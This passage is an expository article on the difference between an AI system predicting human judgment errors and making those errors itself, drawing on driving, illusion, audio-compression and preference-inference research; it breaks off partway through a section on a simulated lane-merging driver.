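# Modeling human biases versus being subject to them in AI world models

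## World models, biases and human-like representations

People misjudge some things in predictable ways. An AI system can model such an error, which means predicting when people will make it and how far off they will be. It can also be subject to the error, which means making it itself, in the same direction and on the same cases.

Suppose a driver is waiting at a junction to cross the road. A car 50 metres away is approaching at 60 km/h and will arrive in three seconds. The driver needs three and a half seconds to cross, but she misjudges the car's speed as 45 km/h, which would give her four. Her own car has an assistance system with a camera and control of the brakes. If the system estimates the speed correctly and predicts that she will judge it to be 45 km/h, it predicts that she will pull out and collide with the other car, so it holds the brakes. If the system instead underestimates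 the speed as she does, it still correctly predicts that she will pull out, but it also predicts that she will cross safely, so it does nothing.

Both versions predict the driver correctly. They differ in their own estimate of the speed, the value a system relies on when it acts or gives a sincere answer. A system can also fail in the opposite way. If it measured the speed correctly and assumed that the driver had too, it would wrongly expect her to wait.

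The figures in this case are invented, and real drivers' errors are less tidy. In *Differences in gap acceptance for approaching cars and motorcycles at junctions*, Lee and Sheppard (2017) showed 17 drivers short videos and photographs of approaching vehicles and asked whether it was safe to pull out. With the vehicle 46 metres away, the drivers answered "safe" for 73.5% of the motorcycle videos and 63% of the car videos. In the photographs, which show distance but not motion, the type of vehicle made no difference. Lee and Sheppard concluded that drivers probably underestimate the speed of motorcycles relative to cars.

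For cars alone, the evidence on how people misjudge speed is mixed. *An investigation of perceived vehicle speed from a driver's perspective* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2017) cites a field study in which pedestrians underestimated speeds above 40 km/h in sunny weather and judged lower speeds accurately. However, *A remark on driver estimation of the time of collision* (Solomon, 1973) treats it as known that drivers underestimate the low speeds of oncoming cars and overestimate the high ones. A system that simply assumed people underestimate speed would often predict their judgments badly.

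### World models and the people in them

The assistance system can brake in time only if it has an internal representation of the road that predicts what will happen next. Researchers call this a world model, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of the term is still unsettled. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines it as a model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that the true state is generally hidden. The assistance system therefore has to form a belief about its surroundings from camera images and revise it as new images arrive. The same paper traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described intelligence as building an internal model of reality and running it before acting.

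Much of what a system can't observe at a junction is in the driver's mind. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a physical world model from a "mental world model", which covers people's goals and intentions, among other things. In the broad sense, a world model includes both. It is whatever in a system represents how things are and what will happen, including what people will think and do. Its human model is the part that predicts what people perceive, believe, judge or choose.

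A human model can be quite small. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, built one for drivers who turn left across the path of an oncoming car, with use in automated vehicles in mind. Sixteen people drove in a simulator where the oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away and four, five or six seconds from arrival. In the model, evidence for going builds up at an average rate of

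α (T + βd − θ)

where T is the time until the car arrives, d is its distance, β is the weight that the driver gives to distance, θ is the point at which the evidence turns from "stay" to "go", and α sets how strongly the evidence counts. Random fluctuation is added on top. The driver decides when the total reaches an upper limit (go) or a lower one (stay), and both limits close in as the car gets nearer.

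The drivers went more often when they had more time. With the same time left, they also went more often when the car was farther away, even though such a car is moving faster. If only the time to cross mattered, distance would make no difference once the time was fixed. Zgonnikov and colleagues did not measure what speed the drivers perceived, so the drivers may have misperceived the car's approach, or they may simply like to keep a margin of distance. In either case, the model predicts the human decision from the actual time and distance, so it does not need incorrect values for the car.

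A world model of this kind therefore contains claims at two levels, such as "the car is doing 60" and "the driver believes that the car is doing 45". The second claim is true even though the driver's belief is false. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model, and allows that the real world may work differently from that model. Representing the driver's mistake accurately does not increase the difference between the model and the world, but making the same mistake about the car's speed does.

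### Encoder, representation and readout

Most current systems keep their world models inside neural networks, where no one can directly look up a value such as the speed of a car. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation. Another part, called a readout, computes a particular answer from that list.

Suppose an encoder reduces a video clip to two numbers: the angle a vehicle takes up in the image and the rate at which that angle grows. For a vehicle of width W at distance D, approaching at speed v, the angle is about W/D and its growth rate is about Wv/D². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives D/v, the time until arrival. For a car 1.7 metres wide, 50 metres away and approaching at 60 km/h, the angle is 0.034 radians and grows at about 0.0113 radians per second, so the time until arrival is three seconds. One readout does this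 division to produce the system's own estimate.

A separate readout can predict the driver from the same two numbers. Say that she cannot notice growth slower than 0.005 radians per second. The car is well above this threshold. A motorcycle 0.7 metres wide, at the same distance and speed, grows at about 0.0047 and falls below it, so this readout predicts that she will see the motorcycle as almost standing still. The division still gives three seconds. (The threshold figure is made up, but Lee and Sheppard offer a threshold of this kind as another possible explanation of their result.)

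All of this depends on which information the encoder keeps. If it rounded slow growth down to zero, no readout could recover the motorcycle's arrival time from these two numbers.

A representation in a real network is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore often study the distances between representations. Inputs that a network treats as similar have representations that are close together.

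Language models do the same with text, and their stage of training matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. People wrote most of that text and made mistakes in it, so a base model must predict the mistakes too if it is to predict well. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to be helpful, correct or able to reason. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A base model continuing a careless student's homework should give "ten cents" substantial probability, because the student would probably write that. Developers want a post-trained model to answer five.

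### Bias, noise and ignorance

A bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of correctness. Noise is random variation in judgments from one occasion to the next. An experiment can separate the two by giving the same person the same case many times.

Wessels and Oberfeld (2024), in *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, did this with 26 people in virtual reality. Each participant stood at a kerb and watched a car approach for three seconds. The car then vanished, and the participant pulled a trigger at the moment when it would have arrived. Some of the cars held a steady speed and others accelerated. Earlier work had found that people judge an accelerating object as if it would keep its present speed, which means that they divide its distance by its speed at that moment. For a car with speed v, constant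 acceleration a and true arrival time T, this rule gives

T + aT²/(2v)

so the estimate is always too long, and the error grows with the square of the time. One of the cars in the experiment was doing 20.8 km/h when it vanished, was accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and was five seconds away. The rule puts it more than nine seconds away. The participants' estimates fitted the rule: at a given distance and speed, they gave accelerating cars about the same arrival time as steady ones.

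Each participant judged each combination of conditions ten times. The scatter among those ten answers is noise, and it was larger when the average estimate was longer. Averaging removes most of the scatter but not the overestimate. Feedback did not remove the overestimate either. In an earlier experiment that Wessels and Oberfeld describe, people learned after each trial how far off they had been. They changed their answers but still failed to distinguish accelerating cars from cars moving at constant speed.

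Ignorance is also different from bias. A driver who cannot see round a bend does not know whether a car is coming. If she puts the chance at one in three, and a car comes one time in three on such bends, her judgment is not biased. To predict her judgment, a system has to keep track of what she has seen, and if she were biased, it would also have to model how she uses that information.

Bias and missing information are not always easy to tell apart. People notice acceleration only once an object's speed has changed by roughly 15 to 25 percent, so the participants at the kerb lacked some of the information they needed. When Wessels and Oberfeld added a light on the windshield that showed whether the car was accelerating, though not how hard, the overestimates shrank. The original error is still a bias because people consistently responded to the missing information by treating the acceleration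 as zero.

In a bias in judgment under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous in the 1970s, most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. But when both probabilities are divided by four, most people prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The usual standard for such choices is expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. If u is the value that someone places on a sum, with u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 times u(4,000), and the second requires it to be less. No values satisfy both, so anyone who makes both choices departs from the standard, and people consistently depart from it in the same direction.

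These people know the odds and need not be wrong about any fact. The standard they violate is consistency, which some philosophers and economists reject as a rule for rational choice. A prediction of when a car will arrive can be checked against a clock, but whether a choice under risk is an error depends on the standard used, which is why the definition of bias requires the standard to be stated.

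### Human-like representations

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' internal representations agree. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2025), Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues divide the research into work that measures this agreement, work that brings two sets of representations into a shared space for direct comparison, and work that increases the agreement by changing at least one of the systems. The systems may be two people, a person and a monkey, or two networks. The relevant systems here are a network and a human population.

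Researchers usually compare a network's representations with people's by looking at which things each treats as similar. An experimenter shows people three pictures and asks which is the odd one out, then checks whether the network's representations put the other two closest together. Often they do not. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, describe an image classifier that placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds, whereas people group lizards with other animals.

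Researchers have practical reasons for wanting to close this gap. One is generalization from few examples. A network that already groups animals together can learn the label "animal" from a single picture of a lizard and apply it to a dog, whereas a network that groups by texture may apply it to a pineapple. Another reason is robustness. Human vision copes with changes of setting that badly degrade a network's accuracy, and researchers hope that some of this comes from the way people organize what they see. People's confidence also tends to track their accuracy on such tasks, while networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a method called AligNet to train existing vision networks toward human similarity judgments, and reported gains in both generalization and robustness. Researchers also hope to make communication easier. If someone asks a household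 robot for "something like this", the request works better when the robot's measure of similarity matches the user's.

All of these reasons treat human judgments as a source of knowledge, but those judgments also contain human errors. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions and that perfect alignment may not always be desirable. They leave for future work the question of how to learn from human knowledge "without adopting human imperfections". This is hard to do with odd-one-out answers. Researchers can check a driver's estimate of speed against the car's actual speed, but they have no comparable measurement to tell them which similarity judgments reflect knowledge and which reflect mistakes.

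## What it is to model a bias and what it is to be subject to one

Four quantities are enough to define both properties. Let x be the fact, such as the length of a gap in a wall, and let h be a person's judgment of it, averaged over repeated judgments of the same case because judgments are noisy. Let ĥ be the system's prediction of h, and let x̂ be its own estimate of x. The person's error is h − x.

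A system models the bias if its prediction captures h − x on cases whose answers it has not already seen. It is subject to the bias if its own error, x̂ − x, tracks h − x from case to case even though its input was good enough for it to do better.

### A gap and a plank

The following example is an invented illustration. A person judges lengths by eye, in centimetres, according to

h = 0.8x + 10

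A woman judges 50 cm gaps correctly but overestimates shorter ones and underestimates longer ones. She judges a 100 cm gap to be 90 cm and asks a robot for a 90 cm plank to fill it. The robot can also see the gap, and its saw cuts accurately to whatever length the robot sets.

If the robot models her bias and its own estimate of the gap is correct, it inverts the formula to get (90 − 10)/0.8 = 100, so it cuts 100 cm and the plank fits. If the robot is instead subject to the bias, it also estimates the gap at 90 cm. Her request matches that estimate, so it cuts 90 cm and leaves a hole.

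A robot can also measure the gap correctly but have no model of her errors. It knows the gap is 100 cm and hears her ask for a 90 cm plank. Because it assumes she judged the gap correctly, it infers that she wants 10 cm of clearance, and it also cuts the plank to 90 cm. The two mistakes produce the same plank, but we could tell them apart by asking the robot how long the gap is.

The robot that shares her error also correctly predicts that she will say 90, because it assumes that people see what it sees. It has predicted her judgment without predicting any error. If someone tells it that the gap is 100 cm, it will predict that she says 100, while a robot that models the bias will still predict 90. A test of whether a system models a bias should therefore give it the correct answer and then ask what the person will say.

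A system can have both properties. Suppose a robot knows the formula and misjudges the gap as 90 cm. It expects her to say 82 (0.8 × 90 + 10). When she says 90, the formula implies that the gap is 100 cm, which contradicts the robot's own estimate. The length it cuts depends on which of the two it trusts.

| Robot | Own estimate | Prediction from its own view | Prediction when told "100 cm" | Cuts |
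|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the bias only | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Subject to the bias only | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Both | 90 | 82 | 90 | 90 or 100 |

One gap is not enough to establish either property. A robot that underestimated every gap by 10 cm would match her error at 100 cm, but it would estimate a 20 cm gap at 10 cm where she would say 26 cm, so the two do not share a bias. Similarly, a robot that had only stored the fact that she says 90 cm for a 100 cm gap could not predict that she will say 130 cm for a 150 cm gap. Both properties also come in degrees. For example, a robot with half her error on every gap would estimate the 100 cm gap at 95 cm.

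### Shared bias and shared ignorance

By definition, a system is subject to a bias only if its input was good enough for it to do better. Suppose the gap is in another building, and the person and the robot both rely on a drawing that wrongly gives its length as 90 cm. Both say 90, so their errors match. But the errors come from shared ignorance, since neither misused the information it had and a corrected drawing would put both right. A robot subject to the person's bias would say 90 even while looking straight at the gap, and a better drawing would make no difference unless the robot relied on it instead of on what it sees.

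One can check whether the input was sufficient by trying another method on it. If a simple program can correctly measure the gap from the robot's camera image, the image contained enough information.

A system can be subject to a bias even if its input does not determine the answer exactly. The pedestrians in Wessels and Oberfeld's experiment could have shortened all their estimates somewhat and been right on average, though still wrong on single trials. A system that makes the same error from the same images is therefore subject to their bias.

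Whether a system is subject to a bias also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The encoder that rounds slow growth of an image down to zero loses the approaching motorcycle, and the readout behind it does as well as possible with what it receives. But the network as a whole received a video in which the growth was visible, so if people miss the same motorcycles, the network is subject to their error. If this counted as ignorance, so would the error of any network that discarded information it needed.

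### Real cases of the four combinations

Music compression is a familiar example of a system that models a human error without making it. *The perceptual basis for audio compression* (Kohlrausch, 2007) explains that compression relies on masking, which means that people stop hearing noise once it is about 6 decibels below music in the same frequency range. A compact disc stores each sample with 16 bits, and each bit an engineer removes raises the rounding noise by 6 decibels. If the noise always stayed 10 decibels below the music, two bits per sample would be enough.

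An encoder exploits this by cutting the music into stretches of 20 to 30 milliseconds. For each stretch, it predicts how much noise the music will hide at each frequency, then distributes the available bits to keep the noise below those levels. Kohlrausch reports a resulting rate of 92 kilobits per second for CD-quality stereo, about a fifteenth of the disc's rate.

Here x is the noise in the compressed copy and h is the noise the listener hears, which is none. The encoder predicts that the listener will hear none. It also has the original signal, so it can calculate how much noise it is adding, and it needs that figure to keep the noise below the curve.

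The prediction can fail while the encoder's own figures remain correct. *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio* (Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues, 2013) describes an example using Suzanne Vega's song "Tom's Diner", which is almost entirely one voice in the middle. A single-channel encoder gave good quality, but the song sounded much worse when coded in stereo with two such encoders, at twice the total bit rate. Listeners locate sounds by comparing what they hear in each ear, and they heard the noise spread out to either side of the voice. The model of hearing that worked for one channel failed for two, and only new cases reveal this sort of failure.

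Whether masking is a bias depends on the standard. A listener who cannot hear the noise may seem only to lack information, but if the standard is what the recording contains, a listener who calls the copy identical to the original is wrong in a predictable direction. The case for bias is weaker for anything that later works from the compressed file alone. A speech recognizer given only that file cannot detect what the encoder left out, and neither can a listener. Their errors will match, but this is shared ignorance, because the recognizer's input was not good enough for it to do better.

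The best candidates for the opposite combination, a system that is subject to a bias but has no model of humans, are image classifiers that show the Müller-Lyer illusion. In this illusion, a line with fins pointing outward at its ends looks longer than an equal line with fins pointing inward. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, cites reports that two classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-101, show the illusion at least roughly. Developers trained these networks to label photographs, which doesn't require predicting what people will misjudge. Fish show the illusion too, which suggests it comes from something basic in how visual systems work.

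A classifier does not output lengths, so *MindSet* proposes training a decoder, a small program that estimates the length of a line from the network's internal activations. In the training pictures, the fins lie scattered away from the line. The researcher then tests the decoder on pictures with the fins attached. If the network is subject to the illusion, the decoded length should be too long with outward fins and too short with inward ones, and the error should grow as the angle of the fins gets sharper. The decoder could not have learned the illusion itself, because its training pictures contained no attached fins. This method, like all such probes, leaves open whether the decoded length counts as the network's own estimate.

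People can be subject to a bias without modeling it. For instance, owners of an object and potential buyers mispredict each other's prices, although each would have the other's bias if they switched roles.

Language models may both model human biases and be subject to them. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models on 220 judgment and decision scenarios that psychologists wrote, and found answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of four families of bias, cautions that bias terms describe behavior that resembles human bias, without claiming that the cause is the same. The definition used here also makes no claim about a shared cause, and depends only on whether the errors match and whether the input allowed better answers.

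There is also evidence against models being subject to human biases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests of human judgment on the latest commercial models and found that they did not make the errors earlier studies had reported. But these tests have been in textbooks for decades, so a model may know the answers without reasoning better on new problems.

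A language model trained on many accounts of a bias might predict other people's errors well and still make the same errors itself. This seems plausible, but studies of only the model's own answers cannot establish it. To show that a model does both, a researcher would have to ask it for the correct answer and for the answer most people will give, using the same new cases.

A tape measure has neither property, and neither does a driver-assistance system that measures speeds correctly and assumes that drivers do too.

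### Looking longer and being longer

Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and found them equal still sees one as longer. If she then has to cut a plank to match each line, she will cut two equal planks. Her own estimate is the value she relies on, so by the definition she is no longer subject to the illusion, even though her perception has not changed. h also has to refer to a particular judgment, because a system that predicts which line she will say looks longer should give a different answer from one that predicts how long she will cut the planks.

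In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) asked the corresponding questions of vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Watanabe drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions. Some showed the illusion, some reversed the elements that cause it, and some removed them. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered questions about every image, with and without the option of reasoning first.

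When asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent for other figures, Haiku gave the illusion answer in 13% of cases without reasoning and 3% with it, and Sonnet did so in under 1%. Watanabe also told the models the truth before asking how the picture looked, for example by saying that the two lines were the same length and asking which still looked longer. The models then gave the illusion answer in 71% to 89% of cases. This is close to the test described above for a model of a bias, since the system has been told the fact and has to describe an appearance that departs from it.

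The wording "even so" invites a model to name a side, so Watanabe also counted how often the answers that did so chose the side the illusion favors. A model that always preferred the top line would score 50%, because reversing the figure moves the illusion to the other side. Sonnet with reasoning scored 85%, while Haiku without reasoning scored 55%, which is near chance. The models could also usually detect real differences in size. When the lines or discs in plain figures differed by 10%, the models picked the larger one at least 99% of the time in three of the four settings, and Haiku without reasoning did so 77% of the time.

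So these models' readouts conflict for the same picture. The "looks longer" answers could be predictions of what people report, learned from text about illusions. They could also come from a distorted representation of length inside the network, which another readout corrects. Watanabe notes that the data don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the models are hardly subject to the illusion when they state the physical fact.

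That conclusion covers only the readout that produced the answer. Suppose a robot's language component reports that two lines are equal, but its arm uses another readout and cuts two planks to different lengths. The robot is subject to the illusion when it cuts but not when it speaks. When readouts disagree, "the system's own estimate" is ambiguous unless we specify which answer or action the estimate is used for.

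Watanabe's experiment is weaker evidence that the models predict people well. Watanabe collected no human data and took the direction of each illusion from earlier research. The models' predictions were plainly wrong for some figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the effect, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. They apparently recognized the figure and repeated what people usually say about it.

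Recitation can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat older models on classic illusions and altered versions of them. A typical classic illusion shows two equal shapes that look different, and the altered versions make the shapes actually different, by amounts ranging from slight to obvious. The researchers asked each question in two opposite forms ("same?" and "different?") and counted a model as correct only if it got both right.

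GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, was correct on 91.7% of the original illusions and 4.5% of the altered ones. It was correct on 52.2% of figures that had the same kind of alteration but no misleading elements, so difficulty perceiving the figures explains only part of the drop. On size illusions, an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on the altered figures by 64 percentage points and lowered it on the originals by 84.

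If GPT-5 had been tested only on the original figures, it would have seemed almost free of the illusions. It got most of the altered figures wrong, but not in the way people do, since people notice the change once it is large enough. A system can therefore answer famous cases accurately without having a good estimate of its own, or recite the usual human error without having a model of people.

### Do two systems fail on the same items?

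The plank example used lengths, so one could compare the size and direction of two errors. Many tests have answers that are only right or wrong, so one checks instead whether a system and a person fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency.

It starts from the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, c_obs. Two systems that are usually right will often agree by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

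c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose that a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right. By chance, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If 12 of their 20 errors fall on the same pictures, both are wrong on 12 and both are right on 72, so they agree on 84%, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. If only four errors coincided, κ would be zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate systems as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it gave the rest independently.

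Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.331. Between ResNet-50 and a person, κ was 0.068, barely above chance, while between ResNet-50 and a network modeled on the primate visual system it was 0.711. These networks made many mistakes, but mostly not the ones people make. Yet ResNet-101, a deeper network in the same family, reportedly shows the Müller-Lyer illusion. A system can evidently be subject to one human bias and not to others, so a claim that a system models a bias or is subject to one has to specify which bias.

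The networks in that experiment are old, and the measure is noisy. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed later data on 52 networks and found that people were still more consistent with one another than with the networks. Most differences between networks were too uncertain to support a ranking. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around κ can be about 0.2 wide, and Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 pictures.

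Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Suppose that a network gets 95% of pictures right and people get 75%, and that people also fail on every picture that the network gets wrong. The two agree on 80% of pictures, but chance agreement is 72.5%, so κ is only about 0.27, the maximum for these accuracies. If the network made no errors, κ would be zero whatever errors people made. A low κ therefore does not show that the errors a system still makes are unlike people's.

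Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong answer each system gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) pointed out. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one system that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. It compares this to students taking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options probably share a misunderstanding, whereas two who only miss the same questions may have found them hard. The paper's alternative, misclassification agreement, measures how often two systems gave the same wrong answer on the items both got wrong, again corrected for chance.

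Xu and colleagues found many pairs of systems with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily corrupted images where both systems did badly. These images probably contained too little information for anyone to classify, so both systems got the same images wrong but gave different answers. Error consistency cannot separate this kind of shared failure from a shared bias. Misclassification agreement separates them better, though two systems could still agree on a wrong answer because of the image itself, as when a blurred bear really looks most like a cat.

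Neither measure detects whether a system has a model of people, because both compare the system's own answers with people's. A system that predicted every human error but made none itself would have an error consistency of zero, the same as a perfectly accurate system that could not predict human errors. To measure modeling, a researcher would have to ask the system what people will answer and put those predictions into the formula in place of its own answers.

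## Inferring what a person wants from mistaken behavior

The robot that modeled how the woman misjudged the gap worked out what she needed by inverting the formula for her error. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, similarly works backwards from a person's actions to what she wants, which researchers call her reward. This requires a model of how people's wants lead to actions, including the mistakes they make.

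### Running a planner backwards

The usual model is a planner, a procedure that takes a person's wants and beliefs and returns the probability of each action she might take. Her wants are numbers that give the utility of each outcome to her, and her beliefs determine which outcomes she expects from each action. In the most common version, the probability of an action a is proportional to

exp(α EU(a))

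where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action and α sets how reliably she picks the best one. If α is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best action. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. She makes mistakes, but they are random, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

The system uses Bayes' rule to infer what the person wants from an observed action. It starts with a list of hypotheses about what the person wants and gives each a prior probability. It then multiplies each prior by the probability that the planner assigns to the action under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

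Suppose a woman enters a doughnut shop, and an AI system has to infer whether she would rather eat at a vegetarian café. The system gives each preference a prior of 0.5 (all figures here are invented). Its model of how people choose allows for temptation, so someone who prefers the café still enters the doughnut shop with probability 0.6, while someone who prefers doughnuts enters with probability 0.9. The posterior probability that she prefers the café is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45), or 0.40. A model without temptation can explain a café-lover in a doughnut shop only as a random slip. If slips have a probability of 0.1, the posterior falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 0.10.

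Watching her for longer widens the gap. Suppose she does prefer the café but gives in to temptation on six days out of ten. On the other four days she goes to the café, which a doughnut-lover would do with probability 0.1 on any given day. After ten days, the planner with temptation assigns a probability of 0.96 to her preferring the café. The planner without it has become more confident in the wrong answer. It assigns the café only about 0.01, because under its model a doughnut-lover slipping four times is more likely than a café-lover slipping six times.

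*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula in which each hypothesis about a person includes her history of beliefs as well as her goal. The paper then simplifies this by assuming that she knows her environment perfectly, so the observer only has to infer her goal and the state of the environment. The observer lists every combination of the two and, after each action, multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of that action under that combination.

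Assuming that people know the relevant facts is risky when they are mistaken. If a woman walks straight to a box because she wrongly believes her key is in it, an observer that makes this assumption will treat her walk as evidence that the key is there and shift its own estimate toward her false belief.

### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a planner that allows for both false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply she discounts. With k = 1 and the delay in days, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and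 takes the $100.

A person may or may not foresee this change of mind. Evans and colleagues illustrated the difference with two simulated characters walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Both prefer a vegetarian café to doughnuts. Alice, who is naive about her future choices, takes the shortest route to the café. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in when she gets close. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

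Alice's path is strange for someone who simply wants doughnuts, because an identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. So when the model assumed that she knew the area, it inferred that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, or she would not have headed for the café. But she can't value it much more, or she would have kept walking.

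The program can infer a person's biases without knowing them in advance. It computes a joint posterior over the person's preferences, beliefs, steepness of discounting, amount of noise, and type (no discounting, naive or foresighted). Often, several explanations remain possible. For example, if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have chosen the route to avoid temptation, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

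In one test, a character ate doughnuts twice and took Beth's long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behavior. In the case with three meals, 54% of 50 participants thought the character preferred the café. In another experiment, 71 participants wrote their own explanations for a path like Alice's or Beth's, without knowing whether the character's beliefs were accurate. The explanations people gave most often were also the ones the model weighted most heavily. People and the model both favored false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation, which can explain these paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

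The people in these experiments judged fictional characters, who had no actual preferences for the model to get right or wrong. The experiments therefore show only that the model interprets behavior roughly as people do. If people systematically misread each other, a model that matches their judgments may share that bias. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgment. The 54% figure also has a reported margin of seven percentage points, so the true figure could easily be half.

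### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Researchers can't check whether they have inferred a person's wants correctly unless they know what the person actually wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore used only simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They point out that an experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person, and that people's own reports of what they want may be biased too.

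The simulations start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a, the planner weights the worth of every situation s′ that might follow by its probability P and adds the results. The worth of s′ is the immediate reward r plus γ times the value of everything that comes later, where γ is a discount factor between zero and one. The value of s is the total for the best action. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

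Chan and colleagues produced biased people by changing one part of the equation at a time.

| Part changed | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities P | Overestimates or underestimates her control over chance, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Reward r | Gives losses a different weight from gains, and is less sensitive to large amounts |
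| Sum of present and future | Cares about the best single moment rather than the total |
| Discount factor γ | Gives later rewards too little weight, or ignores them beyond a fixed number of steps |

Each bias has a setting for its strength. For the bias about control over chance, the setting is n, and the person's believed probabilities are the true ones raised to the power n and rescaled to sum to 1. If an action really works 80% of the time, she believes it works 94% of the time when n = 2 and about 53% of the time when n = 0.1.

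The measure of success was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to what the person truly wants, averaged over many simulated people. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. In the doughnut example, with one observation of each person, a system that never updates its prior of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69. The planner with temptation lowers this to 0.63, but the planner that assumes random slips raises it to 0.87, which is worse than ignoring what people do.

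Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and the simulated people could have any of 64 sets of wants. When the system treated biased people as noisily rational, its inferences were much worse than with the correct model and could be worse than the prior. The choice of model mattered far more than which bias the person had.

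In a grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, distant one. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In many cases, the system did better than this even with an imperfect model of the person, such as when it knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength. It also did better when it modeled a steep discounter as someone who looks only a few steps ahead, or vice versa. A wrong estimate also does little harm in the doughnut example, where the average log loss is still about 0.63 if the planner assumes that café-lovers give in with probability 0.5 instead of the true 0.6.

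### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that, with the correct model and enough data, a system could infer what people want more accurately from biased people than from perfectly rational ones, whom they had expected to be the easiest to learn from. This was true for at least one strength of every type of bias except the distorted perception of gains and losses, but many other strengths made inference harder. One of the best results came from n = 0.1 in the formula for control over chance, which describes someone who thinks her actions make little difference.

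Their driving simulation shows how this is possible. A driver wants to merge into the right lane between two slower cars while keeping up her speed. The system has to infer how much a driver cares about speed, choosing among four possible weights. The simulated driver plans three, five or seven steps ahead, each a tenth of a second long, then carries out the first step and plans again.

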